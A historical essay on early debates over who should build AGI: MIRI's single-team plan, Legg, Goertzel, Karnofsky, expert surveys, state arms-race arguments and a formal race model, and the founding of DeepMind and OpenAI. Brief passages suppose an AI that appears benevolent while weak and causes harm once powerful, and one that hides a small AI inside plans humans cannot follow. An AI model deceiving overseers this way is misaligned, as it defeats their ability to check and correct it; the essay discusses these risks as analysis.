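Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Before the debate, 45 audience members agreed with Yudkowsky's side and 40 with Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 agreed with Yudkowsky's and 33 with Hanson's, and many more people were undecided than before. In his summary, Hanson wrote that the main issue was whether a few powerful insights into thinking in general remained to be found. He thought such insights were rare. Yudkowsky pointed to the enormous difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees.

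AI's need for content has turned out closer to what Hanson expected. The leading models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and several companies build them by similar methods. This is weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do most of the research, when Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the others.

### Legg's case for backing several teams

Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, shared the Institute's fear but thought its plan would fail. In August 2009 he wrote on his blog that the Institute seemed to believe AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He compared this to betting on one heavily constrained horse.

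Legg proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on others with new ideas. In the background, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

This plan was attractive because nobody in 2009 knew which approach to AGI would work. A single team that chose the wrong approach could do excellent safety research and still not be the first to build AGI. In a 2011 interview, Legg said that researchers could not do much to make a system safe before they understood what kind of system it would be. He also expected the people who built a human-level AI to scale it up themselves, with the AI taking over its own improvement only later. If so, developers would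 have some time for the safety work that he wanted to leave until late.

Legg's plan depends on the parent organisation noticing in time that the moment has come, then slowing its best team down while outside rivals keep going. He called AI his number one risk for the century, but worried that wider alarm might lead large companies or governments to panic in secret and start an arms race.

In 2010 Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. It was a single company with its own research programme, not the parent organisation he had described. Yudkowsky, who had ruled out a start-up for the Institute in 2000, helped DeepMind reach Peter Thiel, who had also funded the Institute.

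Investors could offer far more than the Institute's donors. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million. Vicarious, another AGI start-up, raised $15 million in a single round from Thiel's firm Founders Fund and the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures. A forum post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, imagined that this deal would lead to another $450 million of similar projects over ten years. In that scenario, spending a third of the money on basic AGI research would fund about 1,500 person-years of work, and none of the projects would have a strong incentive to be safe. One commenter on a rationality forum suggested that savers could invest in a pool of relatively safe AGI projects, with the Institute acting as a safety rating agency.

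### Goertzel's open-source alternative

The Institute had for a time also supported an open-source AGI project, Goertzel's OpenCog. It gave OpenCog a grant and made Goertzel the Institute's director of research. In December 2008 Yudkowsky cited both as examples of things the Institute had done to become more credible, and complained that nothing had changed as a result.

By October 2010, Goertzel was one of the Institute's advisers, but he did not share its central belief that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity. He thought this was possible but that nobody had shown it to be likely. He made this argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), a reply to people influenced by the Institute who had been attacking his own AI project online.

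In 2012 he and Joel Pitt made a positive case in "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness". They doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They argued that developers should teach ethics to an AGI through rich contact with people, much as adults teach children, and should keep the early stages of its self-improvement slow, with humans closely involved. They also wanted the theory of AGI ethics to advance alongside the software, and they recommended building AGI sooner, when it would have less powerful technology to exploit.

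Openness suits this approach because many people can look for faults and no small group decides alone what the AGI should value. Goertzel cared a great deal about the second point. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he objected to what he called an elitist strain in the book. He said Yudkowsky expressed this elitism more plainly, in his view that it might be best for a small elite group to develop advanced AI in secret.

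One objection to open-source AGI is that the code also reaches people who will remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Yudkowsky said in the 2011 debate that he would prefer more secrecy in AI research generally, because it would help small groups of talented people stay ahead. OpenCog also lacked money. Goertzel's company Novamente could fund only a little work on it, mostly through paid projects that happened to need improvements to the software.

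Goertzel's other proposal of 2012 is hard to reconcile with his dislike of central control. He suggested that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing dangerous technologies, including a more powerful AI, until people understood the risks better. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly or doing things that most people would oppose. It would have to hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel presented the idea as worth discussing but did not firmly recommend it.

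Anyone who could make those inhibitions reliable would already have solved much of the Friendly AI problem. The builder would also need either the consent of most of the world or enough power to act without it, and a volunteer software project has neither. A government that controlled the surveillance network would be tempted to keep the AI nanny for its own use.

### Karnofsky's doubts about any careful team

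Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the single-team plan on different grounds. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to suppose that the Institute had built a superhuman AI, that it had what it considered an airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. If the Institute then switched the AI on, he put the chance of a disaster at more than 90%. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

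On this view, finding a more careful builder would achieve little. Karnofsky wanted a different kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would carry out the best action it found. He thought a superhuman AGI could also be a tool, and that software developers build tools by default. Because the Institute assumed that AGI would be an agent and was preparing to build one, he concluded that its work, if it had any effect, was more likely to raise the risk than to lower it.

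Supporters of the Institute had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that people so reckless would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, because following it would slow them down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Someone would have to enforce such measures, and a charity has no means of doing so.

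He also saw nothing to suggest that the Institute's staff were suited to coordinating the construction of a Friendly AI. They seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 the Institute had lost $118,803 of its $541,080 annual budget to theft. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, read a draft and accepted much of the criticism, especially of the Institute's past competence.

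### MIRI turns to technical research

Early in 2013 MIRI, as the Institute was now called, moved its effort from strategy to technical research. In October, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the new direction with Karnofsky, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January.

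Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser's other reasons for the change of direction were that nobody else would make the technical progress and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a safe system. He added that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers and more academic interest, and that other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy, rationality and community-building.

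The researchers were a long way from building anything. One early topic, the Löbian obstacle, concerns how an AI that reasons by formal proof can trust a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky said a real AI might never run into it, but he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. In his 2015 review, Goertzel recalled that in the early years many supporters thought Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to solve Friendly AI. By 2015 MIRI was hiring young mathematicians and trying to build a research community.

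Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its system safe. He thought the builder would need to have worked from the start with far more concern than any existing AI project showed. But he said the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". He was conceding that another group might build AGI, although no existing project met his standard at the time.

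He made a similar point with a thought experiment. If the US National Security Agency turned out to have a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude only that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. He did not say whether he would trust the agency with the result.

### A public field or a secret project

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed a decentralised community of brilliant academics on the scale of string theory. Muehlhauser conceded that it was "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky said he did not think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to direct resources towards it.

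Yudkowsky's objection to an academic field was about timing, because he could not imagine a world where everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He estimated that only a tenth of the work concerned the AI's goals. The rest was building the whole system well enough to keep those goals while it improved itself, and other developers could use that knowledge to build an AGI without them. Muehlhauser thought the disagreement was more about this than about whether to involve academics, which he and Yudkowsky were already trying to do.

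Karnofsky expected people to cooperate once they recognised the danger. He said that people had in the past agreed to hold back a technology until they were ready, often with the government taking control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand the danger from AI, and thought a modern president would ignore a warning like the one Albert Einstein sent Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Amodei disagreed. He believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns, and pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously. Muehlhauser remarked in passing that many more approaches would be open to them if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI.

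### What a company might build

Amodei supposed that somebody, "probably in practice it will be Google maybe within 10 or 20 years", would build a system that could see about as well as the human visual cortex and sell it to anyone who wanted to fly a plane or guide a robot. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting it into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he basically would, if the method was fairly well understood and the module only formed beliefs about the world without making decisions. A Friendly AI project could therefore buy important parts from a careless developer.

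However, he thought a safety team probably could not add Friendliness to a complete AI that a company had already assembled from many parts. This was also a serious objection to Legg's 2009 plan, which left most of the safety work until one team was pulling ahead. Steinhardt, by contrast, thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building safety in from the start required the least research, but somebody then had to persuade developers to do it.

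The discussion returned to Karnofsky's tool and whether people could check its advice. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a facility that would cure malaria. The plans might include a small AI, labelled as something that improved the facility's efficiency, and the humans might find the full explanation too hard to follow. Amodei thought that good methods for displaying the AI's predictions would reveal the problem. He suggested that the whole argument depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing and why. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he said that AI researchers had always looked first for methods that worked, and had tried to understand them afterwards if that was easy.

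If Amodei was right, a company might be an acceptable builder of AGI, because engineers have commercial reasons to understand their products. Yudkowsky's view implied that even a well-intentioned company would end up with a powerful system that nobody could correct. Google went beyond components in January 2014, when it bought DeepMind. MIRI published the transcript the same month.

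## 2009 to 2014: governments and militaries enter the analysis

By 2013, some people were treating governments and armed forces as serious candidates to build AGI. Yudkowsky imagined that year that the National Security Agency might be far ahead of MIRI, but he was making a point about his own reasoning and did not think it likely. Hibbard had predicted in 2005 that the US government would take over any project that was winning, and Shulman had said something similar about a leading firm in 2008. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers asked specialists about this, compared AGI with nuclear weapons and modelled a race mathematically. Most of this work is about who would build AGI first and how dangerous that would be, and it contains few direct statements about who should.

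### Two early surveys

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, for researchers working towards AGI. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, everyone answered a standard set of questions and then some individual follow-ups. The surveyors asked people to imagine the first AGI that could pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human. They then asked how likely a strongly negative result for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit built it.

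*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the AGI. Seventeen gave figures that varied among the three possible builders, but there was no consensus about which builder was the most dangerous.

Some of the experts worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it, which can lead them to rank possible builders differently. Someone who fears misuse may distrust an army because armies exist to fight, or an open-source project because anyone can take the code, while someone who fears an accident will care more about how patient and competent the builders are.

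The survey also tested the idea of a government crash programme by asking people to imagine $100 billion a year in funding. Most predictions moved by only a few years (some participants saw a figure of $1 billion because of a typing error). Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Several preferred modest grants to many groups over a "Manhattan Project" devoted to one approach, and mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that had failed. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), a journal article on the same survey, reported that participants were most sceptical about funding concentrated in a few approaches. If these experts were right, a government's greatest advantage over a small team, its money, would count for little. The sums that companies later spent on leading models suggest that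 the experts underestimated the value of money.

Twenty-one people at one conference can't represent a field. AI Impacts also notes that people who attend such conferences are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. Eleven of the participants were academics, including six doctoral students, and the rest came from companies, independent research groups, a nonprofit and a patent practice. None worked for the military. Ben Goertzel, one of the surveyors, also ran an open-source AGI project, which was one of the three kinds of builder that participants had to compare.

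The second survey took place in January 2011 at an Oxford conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, and asked for the probability that each of several types of organisation would build it first.

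Industry, academia and the military or government received the highest probabilities, with no statistically significant difference between the three. Small independent groups, individuals and open-source projects generally received lower ones. Even among people interested enough to attend, few expected AGI to be built first by a small team of the sort the Singularity Institute had planned to be. One participant remarked that government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom added that a state would presumably take over a breakthrough made elsewhere if it looked strategically important, in which case the first organisation to build AGI might not keep it for long.

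They also found a correlation of 0.64 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) between the probability people gave to an open-source project coming first and the probability they gave to an extremely good outcome. It was one of only three correlations, out of more than a hundred, that stayed significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. This does not mean that the participants thought openness would cause a good outcome, since optimists may have found open-source success more plausible. Because most people gave open source a low probability, a few enthusiasts could also account for much of the correlation. The question at AGI-09 was better suited to the purpose because it was directly about how much harm each builder would risk.

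Sandberg and Bostrom called their poll an informal one of "an already self-selected group" and warned that visitors who came together probably held similar views. In his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg wrote that the poll "doesn't prove anything in particular". It is still reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that people who took AGI seriously in 2011 had no settled forecast of who would build it, although neither survey asked respondents who should build it.

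### Why a state might start an AI Manhattan Project

Shulman, now at the Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong tried to work out what a government would do if it believed in an intelligence explosion. They presented a first version of their argument at a philosophy conference in July 2009 and summarised a longer one in 2011 for a book of essays on the singularity.

Shulman and Armstrong thought the military danger of AGI lay mainly in its ability to speed up the invention of other technologies, rather than in robotic weapons. A country with slightly worse drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state might set up an "AI Manhattan Project" in the hope of having advanced AI to itself for months or even years, and then use that time to set off an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could end up many generations behind in technology.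 They thought a gap of that size was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of a single generation of weapons.

To gauge how long a lead might last, they looked at the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, gaps like these would let the leader make its monopoly permanent, with far less money and far fewer deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949. A state that distrusted its rivals, or wanted such power for itself, would therefore have strong reasons to push research forward and bring any system capable of an intelligence explosion under government control.

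Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the Soviet Union got an atomic bomb early partly because its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. A spy who copied an AI program might gain even more, because the copy would be the weapon itself and not just instructions for making one. The lead they describe would last only if the leading state could keep its secrets and move quickly once it was ahead.

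They were just as concerned about accidents during development. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated informally that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal study confirmed it only after the tests. Because the estimated risk was so low, the episode reveals little about whether political and military leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a large risk of global catastrophe, a choice they might face with AGI. An AI might also seem benevolent while it was weak enough to test, then cause great harm once it was powerful.

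Shulman and Armstrong thought people could very probably avoid such accidents by abandoning dangerous designs for safer ones, given plenty of time and one careful, centralised effort. A race would make this difficult, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the winner would keep most of the benefits. A competing state could, for example, speed up research by using more computing power to run AIs faster or in greater numbers, but humans would then be unable to supervise the research in detail. The states with the most optimistic or careless view of the danger would also be the most likely to take the lead.

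A little evidence suggests that soldiers would reason as this argument predicts. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. This was a conversation, not a statement of policy, but it took place before generals had reason to think AGI was near.

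A state that won the race without an accident could still do lasting harm. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences, such as permanent totalitarianism, if the country used it to secure its own position. That power gives a state a reason to build AGI, and gives everyone else reason to hope that no state builds it alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) used much the same reasoning against American proposals to race for superintelligence.

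The abstract focused on states. One reader commented that a corporate arms race might also be worth considering, and gave IBM as an example.

### Why treaties would be harder to verify

If racing is so dangerous, states have a reason to agree not to race. Shulman and Armstrong thought this reason was stronger for AI than it had been for nuclear weapons. The world can usually live with one more nuclear power, because deterrence is fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. But merely developing an AI capable of an intelligence explosion would expose every state to an accident or to domination by whoever built it.

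An agreement would also be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment that inspectors can recognise, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. To verify a treaty, governments would have to accept what the two authors called "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout their territory. Other states can impose sanctions on a country caught with an illegal bomb, but a country that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be able to ignore sanctions. Since ordinary AI brings large economic benefits, few governments would restrict it to avoid a distant and unfamiliar danger.

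Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also thought that cheating on an AGI agreement would be harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear one, because countries can observe each other's nuclear tests from far away. After an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinced the public and politicians that human-level AGI was close, some countries might ban AGI, but others would continue for the benefits, and research would move faster than diplomacy. A ban before that moment would have to distinguish AGI from useful everyday AI, and a recent workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a definitive test for progress towards AGI. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that people should concentrate on guiding AGI's development, which suited their preference for open-source work. Shulman and Armstrong had similar doubts about verification but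 concluded that a treaty, though difficult, might be worth the trouble.

Tomasik cited discouraging evidence about arms control. Ted Greenwood, who had studied nuclear arms control, wrote in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to develop at the time. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. Tomasik also pointed to more encouraging precedents, the international bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but governments gave up much less by agreeing to these bans than they would by giving up AGI.

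The argument about verification relied on AI research having little physical presence, which stopped being true once leading models needed enormous computing centres. Verification remains difficult because the same computers serve civilian and military purposes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) still considered traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and offered alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

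Shulman and Armstrong suggested one way around the problem. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. But somebody would still have to rush to win the first stage of the race. The rest of the world would then have to trust the winner to use its advantage only for enforcement, although Shulman and Armstrong had warned of what a national monopoly could become.

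### The race model when teams can see each other

In 2013 Shulman and Armstrong, now with Bostrom, published the race model described at the start of this history. In its simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The version in which every team knows every other team's capability is closer to an arms race between governments, because states usually try to find out how far their rivals have got.

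In that version, the most capable team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead. Call the gap in capability between the first and second teams *D*. As before, *e* is enmity, so a team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues found that the leader's level of safety is

*s* = *D* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives its AI a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for about a 20% chance of a success worth 1 and an expected value of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5 to it. The expected value is again 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by racing.

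If the leader were more careful and chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for holding back, so it would race. The leader can take full precautions without prompting the second team to race only if its lead is at least 0.5. With the original lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

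The size of the lead varies from race to race, so the paper also gives formulas for the average risk. The table shows the results when μ, the highest possible capability, is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
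| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result the paper calls surprising. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to hurry. A team that knows nothing must choose one level of safety to cover all these cases. When enmity is moderate, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a team that can see it is well ahead has no need to hurry.

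Governments that spy on a rival's AI project might make both sides less careful, and treaty inspections might do the same because they would also reveal who was ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their knowledge secret when enmity is high or skill matters much more than risk-taking, but admitted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They had more confidence in reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims, which they summed up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". They also recommended steering research towards methods that give teams little advantage for neglecting safety.

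The formula *D* / *e* can support opposite policies. A government might conclude that it should merge its project with a rival's, which lowers *e*, or that it should build up the largest possible lead so that it can be more careful. Later advocates of national projects argued for the second policy. The model can't show which is better because it treats the lead and the enmity as separate numbers, while in practice a country that rushes to get far ahead will probably frighten its rivals.

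The model also leaves out most of the differences between builders. Every team dislikes every other team equally, and a success counts as 1 for the winner whether it shares the benefits or sets up a dictatorship. An army and a charity with the same capability would behave identically. The model therefore applies to the danger of accidents, but hardly to the danger of a national monopoly that Shulman and Armstrong had described two years earlier.

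Miles Brundage, who then studied responsible innovation at Arizona State University, doubted the model's central trade-off. In comments for Grace's reading group, published in *Superintelligence 28*, he pointed out that safety and capability may not conflict. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was mainly good for exposing assumptions and inspiring richer models. One member of the group replied that if incentives already favour safety, nobody needs to do much about it, so strategists should concentrate on the cases where they don't. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't show how common those cases are.

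### Whether governments would take over private projects

By 2013 Google and Facebook were obvious candidates to build AGI. Tomasik thought governments would probably end up in control anyway, because powerful countries' militaries would not let private research on something so dangerous continue indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate the private project at some point, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He acknowledged that the US government was generally slow with computers, but thought the Manhattan Project, the space race and the early Internet showed what it could do when it really tried. In a later revision he cited Sam Altman's view that governments would probably have more resources than any company once they got serious.

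Tomasik could think of three ways for a private project to escape government control. An AI might improve so suddenly that nobody in government saw it coming, the developers might stay hidden for long enough, or they might move to a country that would leave them alone. He thought better surveillance would make hiding harder, and that other countries might put pressure on a country that took the developers in.

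He saw some advantages in government control. Two or three governments could negotiate, while a dozen private developers racing each other might be impossible to coordinate. Once governments recognised the problem, they might also be able to impose a moratorium on private work. But they could easily fail to understand the risks, or use AI for totalitarian purposes, and he expected international hostility to make both more likely.

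A friend of Tomasik's worried that even discussing AI arms races was dangerous, because governments that took them seriously might start one sooner. Tomasik thought the risk was fairly small, because films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and governments that thought about it decades in advance would have more time to negotiate and less reason to panic. In 2009, Legg had expressed a similar fear that governments would panic. Anyone who wanted governments to restrain AGI had to explain why it mattered, and that explanation was also the best argument for building it.

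Bostrom similarly forecast in *Superintelligence* that governments would have a strong security motive to nationalise any project that seemed close to superintelligence. If global institutions were powerful enough by then, the project might come under international control. Either outcome depends on officials recognising which project matters, and if they do so only after an intelligence explosion has begun, it may be too late to take control of the project.

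Paul Christiano made a related point in KatjaGrace's online discussion. He thought a company that became economically dominant through AI was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious consequences. The state controls the police and the army, so it could seize a company's factories and computers. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. Whether the state could step in would therefore depend on how fast AI improved, as had much of the earlier dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky.

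A state that took control might still hesitate to use its power. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but did not use it to establish a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single authority with ultimate control over the world. One member of the reading group summarised Bostrom's explanation as risk aversion, since a government would probably refuse a gamble that was as likely to destroy the country as to give it supremacy. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on the same chapter, Walker warned that an AI might lack such human inhibitions. He also imagined a new version of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, in which a dominant country persuades the others to give up their own AI for the sake of global unity.

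### Bostrom on collaboration and the common good

Bostrom's main answer to the race was collaboration between projects. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 28*, he expected it to allow more investment in safety, slow AI progress enough for people to think, reduce the damage from conflict, help teams share ideas about control and spread the benefits more fairly. He thought rivals might find it easier than they expected to agree on how to divide those benefits, because people gain less from each additional unit of wealth. He noted that this might change if future wealth could buy something people never tire of, such as a longer life.

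Tomasik was unsure whether a joint project would be safer, because the partners would share ideas for making AI more powerful as well as safety ideas. Rivals who keep their safety ideas to themselves also withhold these other ideas, which slows everyone down. The answer may depend on what the partners agree to share and on whether anyone outside the project is still racing.

Bostrom thought an international project might need almost unachievable security, perhaps including near-total isolation. Brundage replied that such secrecy makes sense only if AI becomes easy to improve at some point. If progress is long and gradual, a sealed laboratory would cut its scientists off from most of the work in their field. A software developer in the reading group was more worried about quality, because multinational projects often run late and go over budget. He suggested that a single expert team write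 the software while outside teams studied it and looked for mistakes. This would give other countries knowledge and some oversight without requiring them to build the system together.

Timing was another difficulty. Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it and so everyone had reason to accept fair terms. But at that stage few governments thought superintelligence was important enough to need an agreement. As a first step, he proposed that people adopt what he called the common good principle, under which anyone developing superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals".

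The principle sets a purpose without specifying who should build AGI, so a company, an army or an international laboratory could each adopt it, much as any of them could have carried out Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. That made it easy to support, but a builder could endorse it sincerely and still keep the right to decide what benefits humanity. One member of the reading group predicted that everyone would accept the principle before anyone had an advantage, and that whoever gained one would then refuse to share it.

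Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He agreed that AI researchers should learn the principle but was unsure how much progress it represented, since people had long asked scientists to consider the public good. He admired Bostrom's analysis of AI safety but found few concrete proposals in the chapters on strategy. For example, Bostrom mentioned that AI companies might invest in one another but did not explain how to bring this about in a competitive market. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people every day, so there was a case for governing it more democratically whether or not superintelligence arrived.

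Much of the basic research on governments had also yet to be done. In March 2015, Grace listed possible research topics, including how often countries collaborate on major technologies and how likely governments were to monitor, shut down or nationalise a serious AGI project. By 2025, Bostrom had moved towards favouring companies as the builders of AGI.

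## 2014 to 2019: companies founded to keep AGI out of the wrong hands

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine report on the two companies. Bostrom and Tomasik expected governments to take over any project that came close to AGI, but at the time the bidders were companies and rich individuals. Over the next five years, the argument about who should build AGI became largely about which company to trust. The best evidence of this is a set of private emails between OpenAI's founders, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

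### Google's promises to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race between companies. According to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he wanted to manage the dangers of AI by getting the best developers onto a single team. Mallaby describes him imagining elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. The Singularity Institute had once planned something similar for itself, on a far smaller budget.

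DeepMind needed more money than its early investors would provide. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

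He also negotiated terms under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity within Google, an ethics and safety board would oversee its work, and Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or weapons. The founders hoped these terms would let them use a large company's computers without accepting all of its aims.

DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt double-crossed. Few outsiders in 2015 both understood AGI and took its dangers seriously, so the people best qualified to oversee DeepMind were also likely to want a project of their own.

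The military pledge lasted longer, but Google had dropped it by the time *Time* published Perrigo's (2025) interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Google was by then selling the US and Israeli militaries services that included DeepMind's AI. Hassabis denied having compromised. He said the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that anyone could now use fairly good open models for any purpose. A year later Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. *demis hassabis on the new coming age*, a blog post that reports a former employee's failed attempt to prevent this agreement, calls the history of the pledge a cautionary tale.

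Hassabis's point about open models is a reason to think that a refusal by DeepMind would prevent less harm now than it once would have. It doesn't explain why a condition of the sale should lapse. An outsider could not have enforced that condition, because only the buyer and seller were parties to it.

### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he also asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 people in the field. He suggested that a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the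 staff would earn start-up-like rewards if the project worked, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied within two hours that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

Altman gave no argument for his first claim, although Yudkowsky had made a similar one against Bill Joy in 2001. Even if somebody was bound to build AGI eventually, a new competitor might make it arrive sooner and leave every developer less time for safety. Altman did not mention this risk in the email.

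Musk had two complaints about Google. The first was about its co-founder Larry Page, who had told Musk that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. The second was about any single project winning. In a February 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A single project under better leadership would resolve the first complaint, but if that project won, the second would apply to it just as much.

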